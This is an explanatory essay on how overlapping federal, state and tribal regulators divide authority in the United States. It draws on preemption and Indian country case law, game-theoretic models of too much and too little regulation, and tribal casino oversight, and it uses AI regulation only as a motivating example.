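# Overlapping Federal, State and Tribal Regulators, and Gaps in Accountability for AI

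## Three kinds of government and four questions about accountability

In the United States, several governments can regulate the same activity in the same place. The federal government, the fifty states and more than 570 tribal nations are each sovereign, meaning that their power to make law does not come from another government. A casino on a reservation may be subject to all three kinds of government, and so may a mine or a company whose AI system serves customers in every state and on every reservation. Several agencies within each government may also claim authority over the same activity. This overlap sometimes produces many rules, a few of them contradictory. It can also give each authority grounds for thinking that the matter belongs to another, so that no one is held accountable when a person is hurt.

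The law that decides which government may act predates AI. It grew out of disputes over pesticide labels, fishing rights, income tax and crimes on reservations, and a court hearing a case about an AI company will start from that same law.

### Where each government gets its power

Congress can use only the powers the Constitution gives it, and the most important of these for regulation is the power over commerce among the states. The states hold a broader "police power", which *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer from Congress's research service, describes as the general power of governing, for instance to promote public health, safety and welfare. A state therefore needs no specific grant of power to license taxis. But when a valid federal law conflicts with a state law, the federal law prevails, because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes it "the supreme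 Law of the Land".

Tribal power is older than federal or state power. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court described the tribes as distinct political communities that had kept their original rights, and held that Georgia's laws had no force in the Cherokee Nation. A tribe today needs no federal statute to make laws or run courts for its own members, because it never lost the power to do so.

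Congress can limit a tribe's authority, however. In 1885 it gave federal courts power over murder and other major crimes between tribal members on tribal land, and a year later, in *United States v. Kagama*, the Supreme Court upheld the statute. Justice Gorsuch (2025) criticized the reasoning of *Kagama* in *Veneno v. United States*, a dissent from the Court's refusal to hear a case. The justices of 1886 had rejected the government's main argument, that a power over commerce with tribes could reach crimes with no connection to commerce. They relied instead on the idea that tribes were weak and dependent "wards of the nation" whom Congress had a duty to protect. That idea grew into the doctrine that Congress has "plenary" power over tribes, which extends to nearly every part of their affairs.

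Gorsuch thinks the plenary power doctrine has no basis in the Constitution. He can cite a majority of the Court, which wrote in 2023 that Congress's authority over Indians must derive from the Constitution, "not the atmosphere". But only Justice Thomas joined him, and Schulzke (2025) observed in *The Court's Blush* that the refusal left plenary power undisturbed. So in practice, Congress can enlarge or shrink a tribe's power by ordinary statute, but a state cannot.

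### When federal law displaces other law

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law, and sometimes tribal law. In express preemption, Congress writes the displacement into the statute. The U.S. Supreme Court applied express preemption in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026). John Durnell sued Monsanto in Missouri, alleging that about 20 years of using its weedkiller Roundup had given him non-Hodgkin's lymphoma and that the label should have carried a cancer warning. A jury awarded him $1.25 million. But the federal pesticide statute forbids states to impose labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved the label without a cancer warning. The Court held, 7–2, that the verdict imposed a different state requirement, so the claim could not stand. *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn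 Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* (Hjelmaas, 2026) summarises Justice Jackson's dissent. She argued that the actual federal requirement was the statute's standing ban on inadequate labels, and that Missouri law only repeated that ban and so added no requirement.

Field preemption does not require an express preemption clause. Courts infer it where federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that Congress left the states no room to regulate. It displaces even state rules that agree with the federal ones. Nuclear safety is such a field, as Adkins and colleagues explain, so a state may not write its own radiation-safety rules for a nuclear power plant. But California could refuse new plants until there was somewhere to put the spent fuel, because the Supreme Court accepted that the state's reasons were economic.

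Conflict preemption applies when a person cannot obey both a state law and federal law, or when the state law obstructs a federal purpose. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona provision that let state police arrest people without a warrant on suspicion of a deportable offence. The provision allowed state officers to make these arrests in more circumstances than federal law did.

Courts are supposed to begin preemption cases by presuming that Congress did not mean to displace the states' police power. They apply the presumption unevenly, and the Supreme Court has decided several such cases without mentioning it. This makes outcomes hard to predict, which is one reason companies facing unwelcome state laws so often sue.

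How far a federal rule displaces others also depends on whether it is a floor or a ceiling. A floor lets other governments set stricter rules, while a ceiling forbids them to. The federal hazardous-waste statute, for example, lets states impose more stringent requirements. One statute can contain both a floor and a ceiling. Under the federal pesticide law, a state may restrict the sale or use of a pesticide more tightly than the EPA does, but may not add a warning to the label. The dispute over state AI laws is largely about whether there should be a federal ceiling.

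Federal statutes differ in whether they expressly preempt tribal rules. The statute on transporting hazardous materials allows federal law to displace the rules of both states and tribes. Many other preemption clauses mention only "a State", so it is arguable whether they also displace tribal rules.

### Who governs whom in Indian country

Indian country is the legal term for reservations and certain other lands where tribal and federal authority is strongest. The federal definition includes all land within a reservation's limits, whoever owns it, and ownership is often mixed. The federal government holds some parcels in trust for a tribe or its members. Others are fee land, which private owners, many of them not Indian, own outright.

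A tribe has broad power over its own members but limited power over everyone else. The leading case on non-members is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Montana v. United States* (1981). The Crow Tribe had banned hunting and fishing by non-members everywhere on its reservation, including on land that non-Indians owned. The Court held that tribes generally lack authority over what non-members do on such land, with two exceptions, which the law review article *Members Only* quotes in full. A tribe may regulate non-members who enter "consensual relationships" with it or its members through commercial dealing, contracts, leases or similar arrangements. It may also regulate non-members' conduct on such land when that conduct threatens or directly affects the tribe's political integrity, economic security, health or welfare.

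Courts have read the second exception narrowly, though its wording seems broad enough to undo the rule. In 2001, the Supreme Court struck down a Navajo Nation tax on guests at a hotel on non-Indian fee land inside the Nation's reservation, finding that neither exception applied. The Court's summary, reproduced by FindLaw, describes tribal power over non-members on such land as "sharply circumscribed".

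Criminal law limits tribal authority even more. The Congressional Research Service's *Tribal Jurisdiction over Nonmembers* (2013) traces this limit to *Oliphant v. Suquamish* (1978), which denied tribes the power to prosecute non-Indians. Congress has since restored that power for a few categories of crime, including domestic violence.

Two later decisions, both from Oklahoma, had contrasting effects. In the first, *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), Justice Gorsuch wrote for a 5–4 majority that Congress had never abolished the Creek Nation's reservation, so it still existed for purposes of federal criminal law. Oklahoma's courts then reached the same result for the Cherokee, Choctaw, Chickasaw and Seminole reservations. The eastern part of the state, including Tulsa, was therefore Indian country. About two million people live there, and most of them are not Indian. No one lost title to their home,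 but the rulings changed which government could prosecute crimes there.

*McGirt* had expanded the land recognized as reservation, but the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* (2022) made that status less of a limit on state power. Oklahoma had sentenced Victor Manuel Castro-Huerta, a non-Indian, to 35 years for severely neglecting his five-year-old Cherokee stepdaughter in Tulsa. After *McGirt*, the state's criminal appeals court vacated the conviction because it held that only the federal government could prosecute him, and he accepted a federal plea agreement for seven years. The Supreme Court reversed the state court's decision, again 5–4. The majority held that Indian country is part of the surrounding state, and that a state may prosecute crimes there unless federal law or tribal self-government prevents it. The four dissenters argued that a state has no such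 power on a reservation until Congress grants it. The majority changed between the two cases because Justice Barrett had replaced Justice Ginsburg.

Together the cases leave this division of criminal power, apart from states to which Congress has granted more:

| Accused | Victim | Who may prosecute |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Indian | Non-Indian | The state |
| Non-Indian | Indian | The federal government and the state; the tribe only in the categories Congress has restored |
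| Indian | Indian | The tribe; the federal government too for major crimes |
| Indian | Non-Indian | The tribe and the federal government; *Castro-Huerta* left state power undecided |

Regulation and tax are less settled. Trevillion and McBride, in *Reservation Realities*, describe the case of Alicia Stroble, a Muscogee (Creek) citizen who works for her tribe and lives on fee land inside its reservation. Older U.S. Supreme Court decisions bar states from taxing the income of tribal citizens who live and work in Indian country. Oklahoma taxed her anyway, arguing that *McGirt* concerned only criminal law, and in 2025 the state's supreme court agreed, 6–3. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to review the case in April 2026 and gave no reason (Bloomberg Government, *High Court Pass on Oklahoma Tribal Tax Case Has Limited Impact*, 2026). That refusal settles nothing beyond Stroble's case, so Oklahoma's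 governor overstated its effect when announcing that it confirmed the limits of *McGirt*.

The governor has also sent state officers to enforce hunting rules against tribal citizens on reservation land. The state's attorney general has declared this unlawful, and several tribes are suing in federal court. Which land counts as reservation land is also still in dispute. A federal appeals court was due to hear arguments in November 2026 on whether the Osage Nation's reservation exists (Pablo, 2026, *U.S. appeals court to hear two major Oklahoma tribal sovereignty cases*). On the same day, it was also due to consider the Muscogee Nation's authority over Indians who belong to other tribes.

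### A valid rule and no court to enforce it

A government with clear power to make a rule may still be unable to enforce it against another government because of sovereign immunity, the principle that nobody can sue a sovereign without its consent. Congress can remove this immunity from tribes and, within narrower limits, from states. It has also waived much of the federal government's own immunity. Since 1946, people have been able to sue the United States for many kinds of negligence, but not over an official's policy judgements, such as which factories to inspect.

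Two Supreme Court cases show how immunity can make a valid law hard to enforce. Federal overtime rules bind the states as employers, but when a group of probation officers sought unpaid overtime from Maine, the Court held in 1999 that they could not sue the state without its consent, in federal or state court. The federal government could still have sued on their behalf. In 1991, the Court held that Oklahoma could tax cigarettes that a tribal shop sold to non-members but could not sue the tribe to collect the money. The state had to collect it another way, such as by taxing the wholesaler or making an agreement with the tribe.

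Even when a government is immune from suit, a court can often order an individual official to stop breaking the law, and a private company does not gain immunity merely because a government regulates it. Still, anyone asking who is accountable has to check separately whether the rule binds the defendant and whether any court will hear the person who wants to enforce it.

### Two sovereigns, or two agencies of one

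Agencies of the same government can overlap too, but a single legislature can reassign their work. An agency has only the power that its legislature gave it, and the legislature can take that power back. For example, the Secretary of Agriculture registered pesticides under the 1947 statute, and in 1972 Congress put the new EPA in charge instead.

Congress can preempt a state's law, but it cannot abolish the state or order its officials to run a federal programme. A state cannot repeal a tribe's laws. Overlaps between these governments therefore tend to end in a lawsuit or a negotiated division of work. The Indian Gaming Regulatory Act, for example, relies on compacts, which are agreements between a tribe and a state that need federal approval. Some environmental statutes offer tribes "treatment as a state", which lets a tribe run a federal programme on its reservation.

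### Four questions

Four questions help identify who is accountable for an activity: who may set the rule, who checks whether it is followed, who can stop or punish a breach, and where an injured person can seek a remedy. The answer to the first often doesn't determine the others, though people tend to ask only that one and assume it does.

For Roundup, the EPA is the clear answer to the first three questions. It sets the label. Manufacturers must report new evidence of harm to it, and it must review each registration every 15 years. It can punish a company that departs from the approved label, and it can end sales by cancelling a registration. On the fourth question, John Durnell can petition the EPA to change the label and go to court if it refuses, but a new label would not compensate him, and he no longer has a claim over the missing warning.

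The result was different for nuclear power, even though the federal government controls safety there too. In 1984, the Supreme Court let stand an award of punitive damages under state law over a laboratory worker's exposure to plutonium. Congress had provided no federal remedy for people injured in nuclear accidents, and the justices found it "difficult to believe" that Congress had silently taken away the only remedy those people had. Federal control of safety rules therefore does not by itself determine whether injured people can recover damages.

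The same questions help clarify "over-regulation" and "under-regulation", words that usually imply a judgement before anyone has argued for it. Over-regulation means duplicated or conflicting duties, or several separate vetoes, whose burden outweighs the protection they add. The number of regulators is not enough to establish it, because a second inspector may catch what the first one misses. Under-regulation means a recognised harm that no authority prevents or punishes, although at least one could or was meant to. An activity can therefore lack a rule of its own without being under-regulated. Sometimes the whole dispute is over whether a harm counts as recognised. For example, the EPA has repeatedly concluded that glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup, is unlikely to cause cancer, while the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified it in 2015 as a probable carcinogen.

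Oklahoma after *McGirt* is an easier case, since nobody doubts that violent crime is a harm. Federal prosecutors had the power to act, and for many crimes the state no longer did. At the end of fiscal year 2021, the Justice Department was opening cases on only 22% of felony referrals in one affected federal district and 31% in another, and it acknowledged that many people might escape accountability because of "resource constraints". These figures fit the definition of under-regulation for that year, but they are a poor guide to how federal prosecutors would have coped in the long run, because it was the first full year after a sudden transfer of work.

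*Castro-Huerta* restored the state's power to prosecute crimes by non-Indians against Indians, so the state and federal governments now have jurisdiction over the same offences. Whether that overlap is excessive depends on which harms are counted. The majority saw almost no harm, because the tribe could not have prosecuted Castro-Huerta anyway and a state trial does not prevent a federal one. Unlike the majority, Gorsuch in dissent took into account the federal government's promise to the Cherokee that they would live free of state authority.

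## Why several regulators can produce too much regulation or too little

Since *Castro-Huerta*, two governments can prosecute the same crime on the Cherokee reservation. More crimes may be prosecuted as a result, but not necessarily, because each office can leave cases to the other and spend its budget elsewhere. Where people need a regulator's permission, adding a second regulator means that either one can refuse. Lawyers, economists and political scientists have theories of both effects. The theories differ mainly in what they assume a regulator can achieve alone and whether acting benefits or burdens it.

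### Harms that many could address and none does

In 2003 the law professor William Buzbee described what he called the "regulatory commons". The phrase plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which herders overgraze a shared pasture because each one gains from an extra animal while all of them bear the damage. Buzbee focused instead on the officials who might restrain the herders. These officials share an opportunity to regulate, and they tend to leave it unused.

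Suppose that farms in ten states let fertiliser wash into one river, and that fish die near its mouth. Each state can regulate its own farms, and a couple of federal agencies have some power over the water and the fishery, but none of these regulators' territories matches the harm. The state where the fish die has no power over most of the farms, which are in upstream states that have no dead fish.

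Buzbee explains how these two conditions lead to inaction. People who want something done are unsure which office to contact. Some write to a governor, others to a federal agency or to Congress, so each office receives a fraction of the complaints and underestimates how much people care. Officials also have little to gain from acting. One state can't make the other nine restrict their farms, so it may impose costs on its own farmers and still fail to save the fish. Doing nothing is safer for officials, because no law makes them responsible for the river and voters are unlikely to blame anyone in particular. Buzbee adds that people tend to treat the existing situation as the baseline, which makes any change harder to defend.

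He meant this as a correction to the many economic theories that predict too much regulation, but he did not claim that they were wrong everywhere. After a crisis focuses public attention on a problem, officials who had ignored it for years may regulate it strictly. On this account, the same activity can be under-regulated for a decade and over-regulated soon afterwards.

The regulatory commons theory is too easy to apply. Several governments could have dealt with almost any unregulated harm, and officials may also leave a matter alone because they think the harm is small or the remedy too expensive. To show that a regulatory commons is to blame, one would want evidence that officials actually said another government was responsible.

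### Projects that any one regulator can stop

The opposite problem is called an "anticommons." The law professor Michael Heller used the term in 1998 to explain why many buildings in Moscow stood empty in the 1990s while kiosks crowded the streets outside. Anyone who wanted to use a building needed the agreement of several parties, and any of them could refuse. Buchanan and Yoon turned the idea into an economic model in *Symmetric Tragedies* (2000).

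Their example is a vacant lot beside a village, with ample parking a mile away. If anyone may park in the lot, cars crowd in until it is no better than parking a mile away, and its value is gone. A single owner would charge a price that keeps out half of those cars. In another version, one person sells green permits, another sells red ones, and every driver needs both. When the green seller raises her price, some drivers stop using the lot, and the red seller loses those customers too. The green seller doesn't bear that loss, so she charges more for her permits than she would if she sold both kinds. The red seller does the same.

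Suppose the price drivers will pay falls in a straight line as the lot fills: P = v − kQ, where Q is the number of cars, v is the value of a space in an empty lot, and k measures how fast crowding reduces that value. If each of n sellers sets the price that maximizes its own revenue, given what the others charge, each charges v/(n + 1). The lot then holds (v/k)/(n + 1) cars, and the sellers' total revenue, which here measures the value the lot produces, is n(v²/k)/(n + 1)². The results for a few values of n are as follows.

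| Separate permits required | Total price, as a share of v | Cars, as a share of the free-for-all | Value produced, compared with one owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 89% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| 10 | 91% | 9% | 33% |

Requiring a second permit reduces the lot's value modestly, and requiring ten eliminates two thirds of it, even though no seller wants the lot to stand empty.

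Buchanan and Yoon thought that much of modern regulation worked like this. Buchanan had heard in Sardinia of an entrepreneur who wanted to build a resort combining the seaside with a hunting preserve. The project was stuck because several agencies could each block it, including the tourist board, a hotel and restaurant agency and the wildlife protection agency. Buchanan and Yoon also gave the more familiar example of housing permits.

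Buchanan and Yoon were fairly careful about how far the comparison goes. Officials who issue permits may not be trying to make money, and the law may let them refuse only for cause. But an official who sincerely opposes a project may not accept any offer, while two permit sellers can merge or strike a deal. They also accepted that environmental authorities had rightly stopped some projects. The model includes no such projects, so it can measure the harm from a veto but not the benefit.

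The model's benchmark of a single owner is also open to question. A single owner runs the parking lot efficiently only because each extra car crowds the others. Where extra users do not harm each other, even a single owner would exclude too many people. *The Tragedy of the Anticommons in Knowledge* (2015) rejects the model even on the terms of mainstream economics, and calls single ownership a misleading remedy where the shared resource is knowledge.

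### Whether regulators permit or forbid

*Two Dimensions of Regulatory Competition*, a George Mason University working paper by Parisi, Schulz and Klick, sorts overlapping powers in two ways. The first is whether a regulator permits something that is otherwise forbidden, as a licensing board does, or forbids something that is otherwise allowed. The second is whether its decision takes effect alone or only if the other regulators decide the same. In the paper's example, two imaginary bodies, the Ministry of Beards and Mustaches and the Bureau of Mustaches and Beards, both license barbers. If a barber needs a licence from both, either body can stop him from working, but if he needs only one, he can work unless both refuse.

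| | One regulator's decision is enough | All regulators must decide the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Power to permit** | Too many permits | Too few permits |
| **Power to forbid** | Too many prohibitions | Too few prohibitions |

This reasoning assumes that regulators gain something from using their power, such as fees or favours. Suppose a Ministry and a Bureau can both license barbers. If a barber needs only one licence, getting it from the Ministry makes the Bureau's worthless. Each body ignores the loss it causes the other, so between them they issue more licences than they would if they acted together. If a barber needs both licences, having one makes the other more valuable. Each body then ignores the benefit to the other, so they issue fewer licences than they would if they acted together. The same reasoning applies to prohibitions. A single regulator, or several that coordinate perfectly,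 would take these effects into account.

"Too many" and "too few" here are relative to what the regulators would jointly choose, which is not necessarily good for the public. Parisi and colleagues conclude that unifying regulators' powers is best if the regulators are well informed and public-spirited. If regulators mostly serve themselves, fragmentation can protect people from them, provided that any one body can grant a permit and that all must agree to a prohibition.

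In the table, the Sardinian resort belongs at the top right, because every agency had to approve it. The effect would be the same in practice if the resort were legal by default and any agency could ban it, which is the bottom left. The polluted river is closer to the bottom right, because one state's restrictions do little unless the other states join in.

As evidence, Parisi and colleagues point to the 1990s, when private business grew quickly in China and slowly in Russia. China's central government could remove local officials who demanded too much of businesses, while Russia's mostly could not remove elected governors. The contrast fits their model, but it is weak evidence because the two countries differed in so many other ways.

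Whatever their motives, equally strict regulators can block more projects when all of them must approve than when one approval is enough. Suppose three regulators each approve a project with probability 0.8, and decide independently. If all three must approve, the chance of approval is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. If one approval is enough, the project fails only when all three refuse, so the chance of approval is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.992.

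Suppose three regulators decide independently, and each approves 80% of good projects and mistakenly approves 20% of bad ones. Requiring all three approvals blocks nearly half of the good projects but lets through fewer than 1% of the bad ones. Requiring only one approval lets through almost all the good projects but also 49% of the bad ones. Whether the vetoes amount to over-regulation therefore depends on how many projects are bad and how much harm they do. If all three regulators rely on the same consultant's report, they will usually agree, and the extra approvals will add delay without stopping many more bad projects.

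### Who pays for enforcement

When several agencies can each enforce a rule alone, a table in Parisi and colleagues' working paper implies too much enforcement, while Buzbee would expect too little. They disagree because a regulator in that paper profits from using its power, whereas bringing a case often takes an agency's staff time and money and causes it political trouble, and the benefits go to everyone.

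Diekmann (1985) analysed a game with this structure in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. Suppose N agencies could each stop a company from dumping waste. Acting costs an agency c. If at least one acts, every agency gets a benefit b, because a harm it cares about has ended. Otherwise, they all get nothing. Because b is larger than c, a sole regulator always acts.

When there are two or more agencies, each would prefer that another act, but none can safely assume that another will, since the harm continues if they all hold back. The game has N equilibria in which one agency acts and the others don't, where an equilibrium is a stable outcome in which no agency would gain by changing its own choice. A law that names the agency responsible in effect picks one of these. If nothing distinguishes the agencies, though, they can't know which of them should act, so game theorists look at the symmetric equilibrium,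 in which each agency holds back with the same probability q.

An agency that acts gets b − c for certain. An agency that holds back gets b unless the other N − 1 agencies all hold back too, which happens with probability q^(N−1). In equilibrium the two choices must be equally good, because otherwise every agency would pick the better one:

b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1)), which gives q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)).

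The harm goes unaddressed when all N agencies hold back, and the probability of that is q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). If acting costs half of what it is worth to each agency, so that c/b = 0.5, the numbers are:

| Agencies able to act | Chance that a given agency acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 29% | 35% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% |

Each agency becomes less likely to act as the group grows. More surprisingly, the chance that no agency acts also rises, so ten potential enforcers are more likely to fail than two. The agencies gain nothing on average by sometimes holding back, since each one's expected payoff is b − c, the same as if it always acted. Higher costs make failure more likely, and at c/b = 0.8, two agencies both hold back 64% of the time.

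Gailmard, in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, found a similar problem among the legislators who oversee an agency. Audits are expensive, and when one overseer pays for an audit, all the others learn its findings. At some audit costs, several overseers therefore monitor less than would serve their joint interests.

Several of the game's assumptions don't hold for real agencies. An agency head who wants publicity gets credit for acting that other agencies don't share. If the credit is worth more than the case costs, every agency will want to act, and the likely result is duplicate investigations. This is probably why famous scandals attract so many regulators. Officials have less reason to act on the diffuse harms Buzbee describes, because they can't expect much credit for dealing with part of one.

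Agencies' stakes are also rarely equal. If one agency plainly has the most to lose, the others may expect it to act, and its best choice is then to do so. This works only if the agencies agree on which one has the most to lose. The assumption that b exceeds c can also fail, in which case having a sole regulator does not help. After *McGirt*, federal prosecutors in Oklahoma often had sole responsibility but too few staff, and clarifying whose job it was would not have fixed the shortage.

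Agencies can also talk to each other and watch what the others do, whereas the players in the basic game choose at the same time. Diekmann concluded that the game has a definitive rational solution only if the players can communicate freely.

### Experiments on the volunteer's dilemma

Laboratory tests support only part of the theory. The largest test, *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018), put 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia into groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. Each person decided once whether to volunteer, without seeing anyone else's decision. If anybody in the group volunteered, every member received €10, and each volunteer paid either €5 or €8.

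| Group size | Volunteered at a cost of €5 | Volunteered at a cost of €8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 20% |
| 15 | 20% | 11% |
| 39 | 23% | 23% |
| About 100 | 21% | 18% |

When volunteering cost €5, groups of three behaved almost exactly as the equilibrium predicts, and 67% of them had a volunteer. At €8, only 41% did. For groups of 15 at a cost of €5, the equilibrium predicts that nobody will volunteer in about 48% of groups, but all 16 groups of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, whatever the cost.

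Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, had people play 20 rounds in groups of 2 to 12. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but larger groups were more likely to have at least one volunteer. The claim that ten enforcers are more likely to fail than two should therefore be treated as an artifact of the model. The finding that small groups often have no volunteer is better supported, and it is relevant here because most regulatory overlaps involve only a handful of authorities.

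The large groups also duplicated effort. In the biggest low-cost group, about 20 of the 103 people spent €5 to do what one of them could have done. This duplication cost the group little, since it still earned 90% of the most it could have. If 20 regulators did the same, the company under investigation would also bear the cost of answering all of them.

Letting people see each other's choices helps only somewhat, because they may still wait for someone else to act. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to make an investment that benefited all. About 84% of the groups did so, but two thirds of those investments came at the very last moment. Regulators usually have no such deadline for stopping someone from dumping waste, so they can wait much longer for each other to act.

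These experiments don't show how agencies behave, because the players were individuals with a few euros at stake, no statutory duties and no legislature to question them afterwards. Evidence from actual bureaucracies is more limited, and some of it concerns the burden of overlap on the people who must comply. *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, by Xiong, Wang and colleagues, examined public-private partnerships in China and found that contractors' compliance costs were higher where bureaucracies overlapped more, though the relationship was not linear. The study does not show whether the extra scrutiny prevented any problems.

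### The case for overlap

The classic defence of duplication in government comes from the political scientist Martin Landau. In 1969 he described a flight on which something went wrong with the rudder. The pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft to compensate, and explained that all planes had such safety factors built in. Landau applied the same reasoning to government. Reformers who cut an organization down to the fewest possible parts save money, but they also remove its means of noticing mistakes. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes Landau as saying that in such an organization "error could not be detected".

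The arithmetic is the same as for permits. If three inspectorates each miss a violation 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three miss it in only 0.8% of cases. In *The Underappreciated Dilemmas of Overlapping Financial Regulations*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, law professor Matthew Turk makes a related argument about rules. When nobody knows which rule will work, using several spreads the risk, much as an investor does by holding shares in many companies. But Turk doesn't think overlap is always good, because some rules reinforce each other while others do the same job and lose value in combination. Agencies usually estimate the costs and benefits of each rule by itself, so they can't tell which kind they have.

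Landau's analogy overlooks that an agency, unlike a plane's main system, may well do less because it has a backup. Ting (2003) built this reaction into a formal model in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*. In the model, a political principal, such as a legislature, decides how many agencies to assign to a task. The agencies have their own views about policy and choose how hard to work.

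Ting found that redundancy can help the principal when the agencies don't share its goals. It helps less if even one agency roughly agrees with the principal, and several agencies can then achieve less than one would because of free riding. A second agency may also be unnecessary if the principal can take the job away from the first. Roughly, then, the case for adding a backup is stronger when the principal distrusts the agency in charge.

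Gersen (2013), in *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street*, treats overlap as something Congress often creates on purpose. When Congress divides a field between two agencies, it can give each an exclusive part or let them share, and it can cover the whole field or leave some of it to neither. A gap can therefore arise because no agency received the power, or because several did and none used it. A new statute can fix the first kind of gap, but the second may need money or a clear decision about which agency acts first.

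Gersen's main example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010. Under parts of it, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission may each enforce the other's rules. This gives Congress the knowledge of both agencies. It also gives Congress a means of control, because competing agencies have a reason to develop expertise and report what they know. If one invests in expertise and the other doesn't, Congress can give authority over the whole field to the one that did.

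Gersen acknowledges that two possible enforcers don't guarantee more enforcement, since each may wait for the other to bear the cost. If Congress sees only results and not effort, both may shirk, and it may be unclear afterwards which was responsible. The threat of losing jurisdiction also motivates only agencies that want to keep it, and the political scientist James Q. Wilson observed that even agencies keen to expand often avoid new responsibilities. Foarta (2022) is more optimistic in *How Organizational Capacity Can Improve Electoral Accountability*, which argues that giving one policy to several agencies of different capacity can help voters hold politicians to account.

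Much of this case for overlap depends on having someone above the agencies who can compare their work and reassign the job. Congress can do that with two federal commissions. It has much less control over a state and a tribe that regulate the same mine, since neither government reports to it. Voters can't easily supervise them either, because people near the mine may vote in tribal elections, state elections, or both, and the officials who failed them may not answer to them.

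## Tribal casinos under three regulators

When a tribe and a state can both assert jurisdiction over a business, neither has to accept the other's view of who should regulate it. Congress settled this question for gambling by statute, after a Supreme Court decision left the states with very little say.

In the 1980s the Cabazon and Morongo Bands, two small tribes in Southern California, ran bingo halls whose customers were mostly non-Indian. The Cabazon Band also ran a card club. California allowed only charities to offer bingo, with unpaid staff and prizes of at most $250 a game. It tried to apply those rules to the tribes, relying on a 1953 statute in which Congress had extended California's criminal law to reservations.

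In *California v. Cabazon Band of Mission Indians* (1987), the Court ruled 6–3 for the tribes. It read the 1953 statute as letting California prohibit conduct on reservations but not regulate it. Because California ran a lottery and allowed card rooms and bets on horses, the Court concluded that the state regulated gambling rather than prohibiting it. California also feared that tribal bingo would attract organized crime, but the majority thought this concern did not outweigh the federal and tribal interest in tribes supporting themselves.

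Tribes in many states could now offer gambling under their own rules. Congress responded with the Indian Gaming Regulatory Act of 1988, which gave the states a part in regulating casinos and created a federal regulator, the National Indian Gaming Commission. Many tribes opposed the law. Tribal gambling took in about $100 million a year at the time. The commission's *NIGC Announces $46.2 Billion in FY 2025 Gross Gaming Revenues* (2026) reports revenue more than 400 times as high, from 545 establishments that 246 tribes run in 29 states.

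### Three classes of gambling

The Act sorts gambling into three classes and gives each a different set of regulators. Class I covers traditional games at tribal ceremonies and social games for prizes of little value. Class II covers bingo, similar games, and some card games in which players bet against each other rather than the house. Class III is everything else, including slot machines, roulette and craps.

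| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who licenses** | Tribe | Tribe; the federal commission reviews key staff | Tribe, and the state if the compact says so; the federal commission reviews key staff |
| **Who audits** | Tribe | Independent accountants; the federal commission | Independent accountants; the state if the compact says so; the federal commission mostly on request |
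| **Who inspects** | Tribe | Tribe and federal commission | Tribe, and the state if the compact says so; the federal commission within limits |
| **Who punishes** | Tribe | Tribe and the federal commission's chair | Tribe, the federal commission's chair, and the state as the compact provides |

A tribe may offer class III games only in a state that permits such games, and it normally needs a compact with that state. The Senate committee that drafted the Act expected compacts to vary widely, with some leaving nearly all the regulation to the tribe and others giving it to the state. This flexibility is partly why the compact is a possible model for other fields. The Act bars states from taxing tribal gambling but lets them charge tribes for the cost of regulating it.

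### One slot machine

Before a tribe can offer slot machines, the chair of the federal commission must approve its gambling ordinance, and the tribe and state must have a compact that allows the machines. The compact goes to the Interior Department, which has 45 days to approve or reject it.

The machine's hardware and software must then pass a test. Washington State tests machines in its own laboratory before casinos install them, according to *Indian Gaming* (2015), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Elsewhere, a regulator may just read the results of a test done by someone else.

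Federal rules classify anyone with access to the cash and accounting records inside a gambling machine as a "key employee". The tribe's gaming commission investigates that person's background, decides whether to grant a licence, and sends the federal commission a notice of its findings. If the federal commission objects within 30 days, the tribe must reconsider. In fiscal year 2014 the federal commission received more than 42,600 of these notices, including those for managers, and objected to nearly 40 applicants. Some states also run their own checks.

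Once the machine is on the floor, the tribal commission watches it by camera and enforces the rules for counting its money. The state's role varies. When GAO reviewed state oversight, New York had officers in its tribal casinos around the clock, Wisconsin received daily electronic reports from its casinos, and Colorado did no monitoring. An independent accountant audits the casino's finances every year, and the tribe sends the result to the federal commission. Federal staff also visit, but they generally ask the tribe's permission before checking the controls on a class III machine.

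If cash goes missing from the machine, the tribal commission can suspend the employee's licence, and federal prosecutors can bring theft charges. The state can use whatever procedure the compact gives it. The federal commission's chair can issue a notice of violation or impose a fine if someone broke the Act, a federal regulation or the tribe's own ordinance. The chair can also temporarily close the casino for a substantial violation.

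A customer who thinks the machine cheated them has fewer options. Rand and Light (2005), two University of North Dakota academics, told the Senate that tribal ordinances may set up review boards to hear patrons' disputes. Tribal immunity will usually block a customer who sues in state or federal court instead, unless the tribe has waived it, as some compacts require.

The machine beside this one may look identical but have different regulators. If its spinning reels display a game of bingo played against people at linked machines, it is class II. The state has no role in regulating class II machines, and the federal commission's standards for surveillance and handling money are binding. In 2014, nearly two thirds of tribal gambling operations offered both classes.

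### Thousands of regulators, and who pays them

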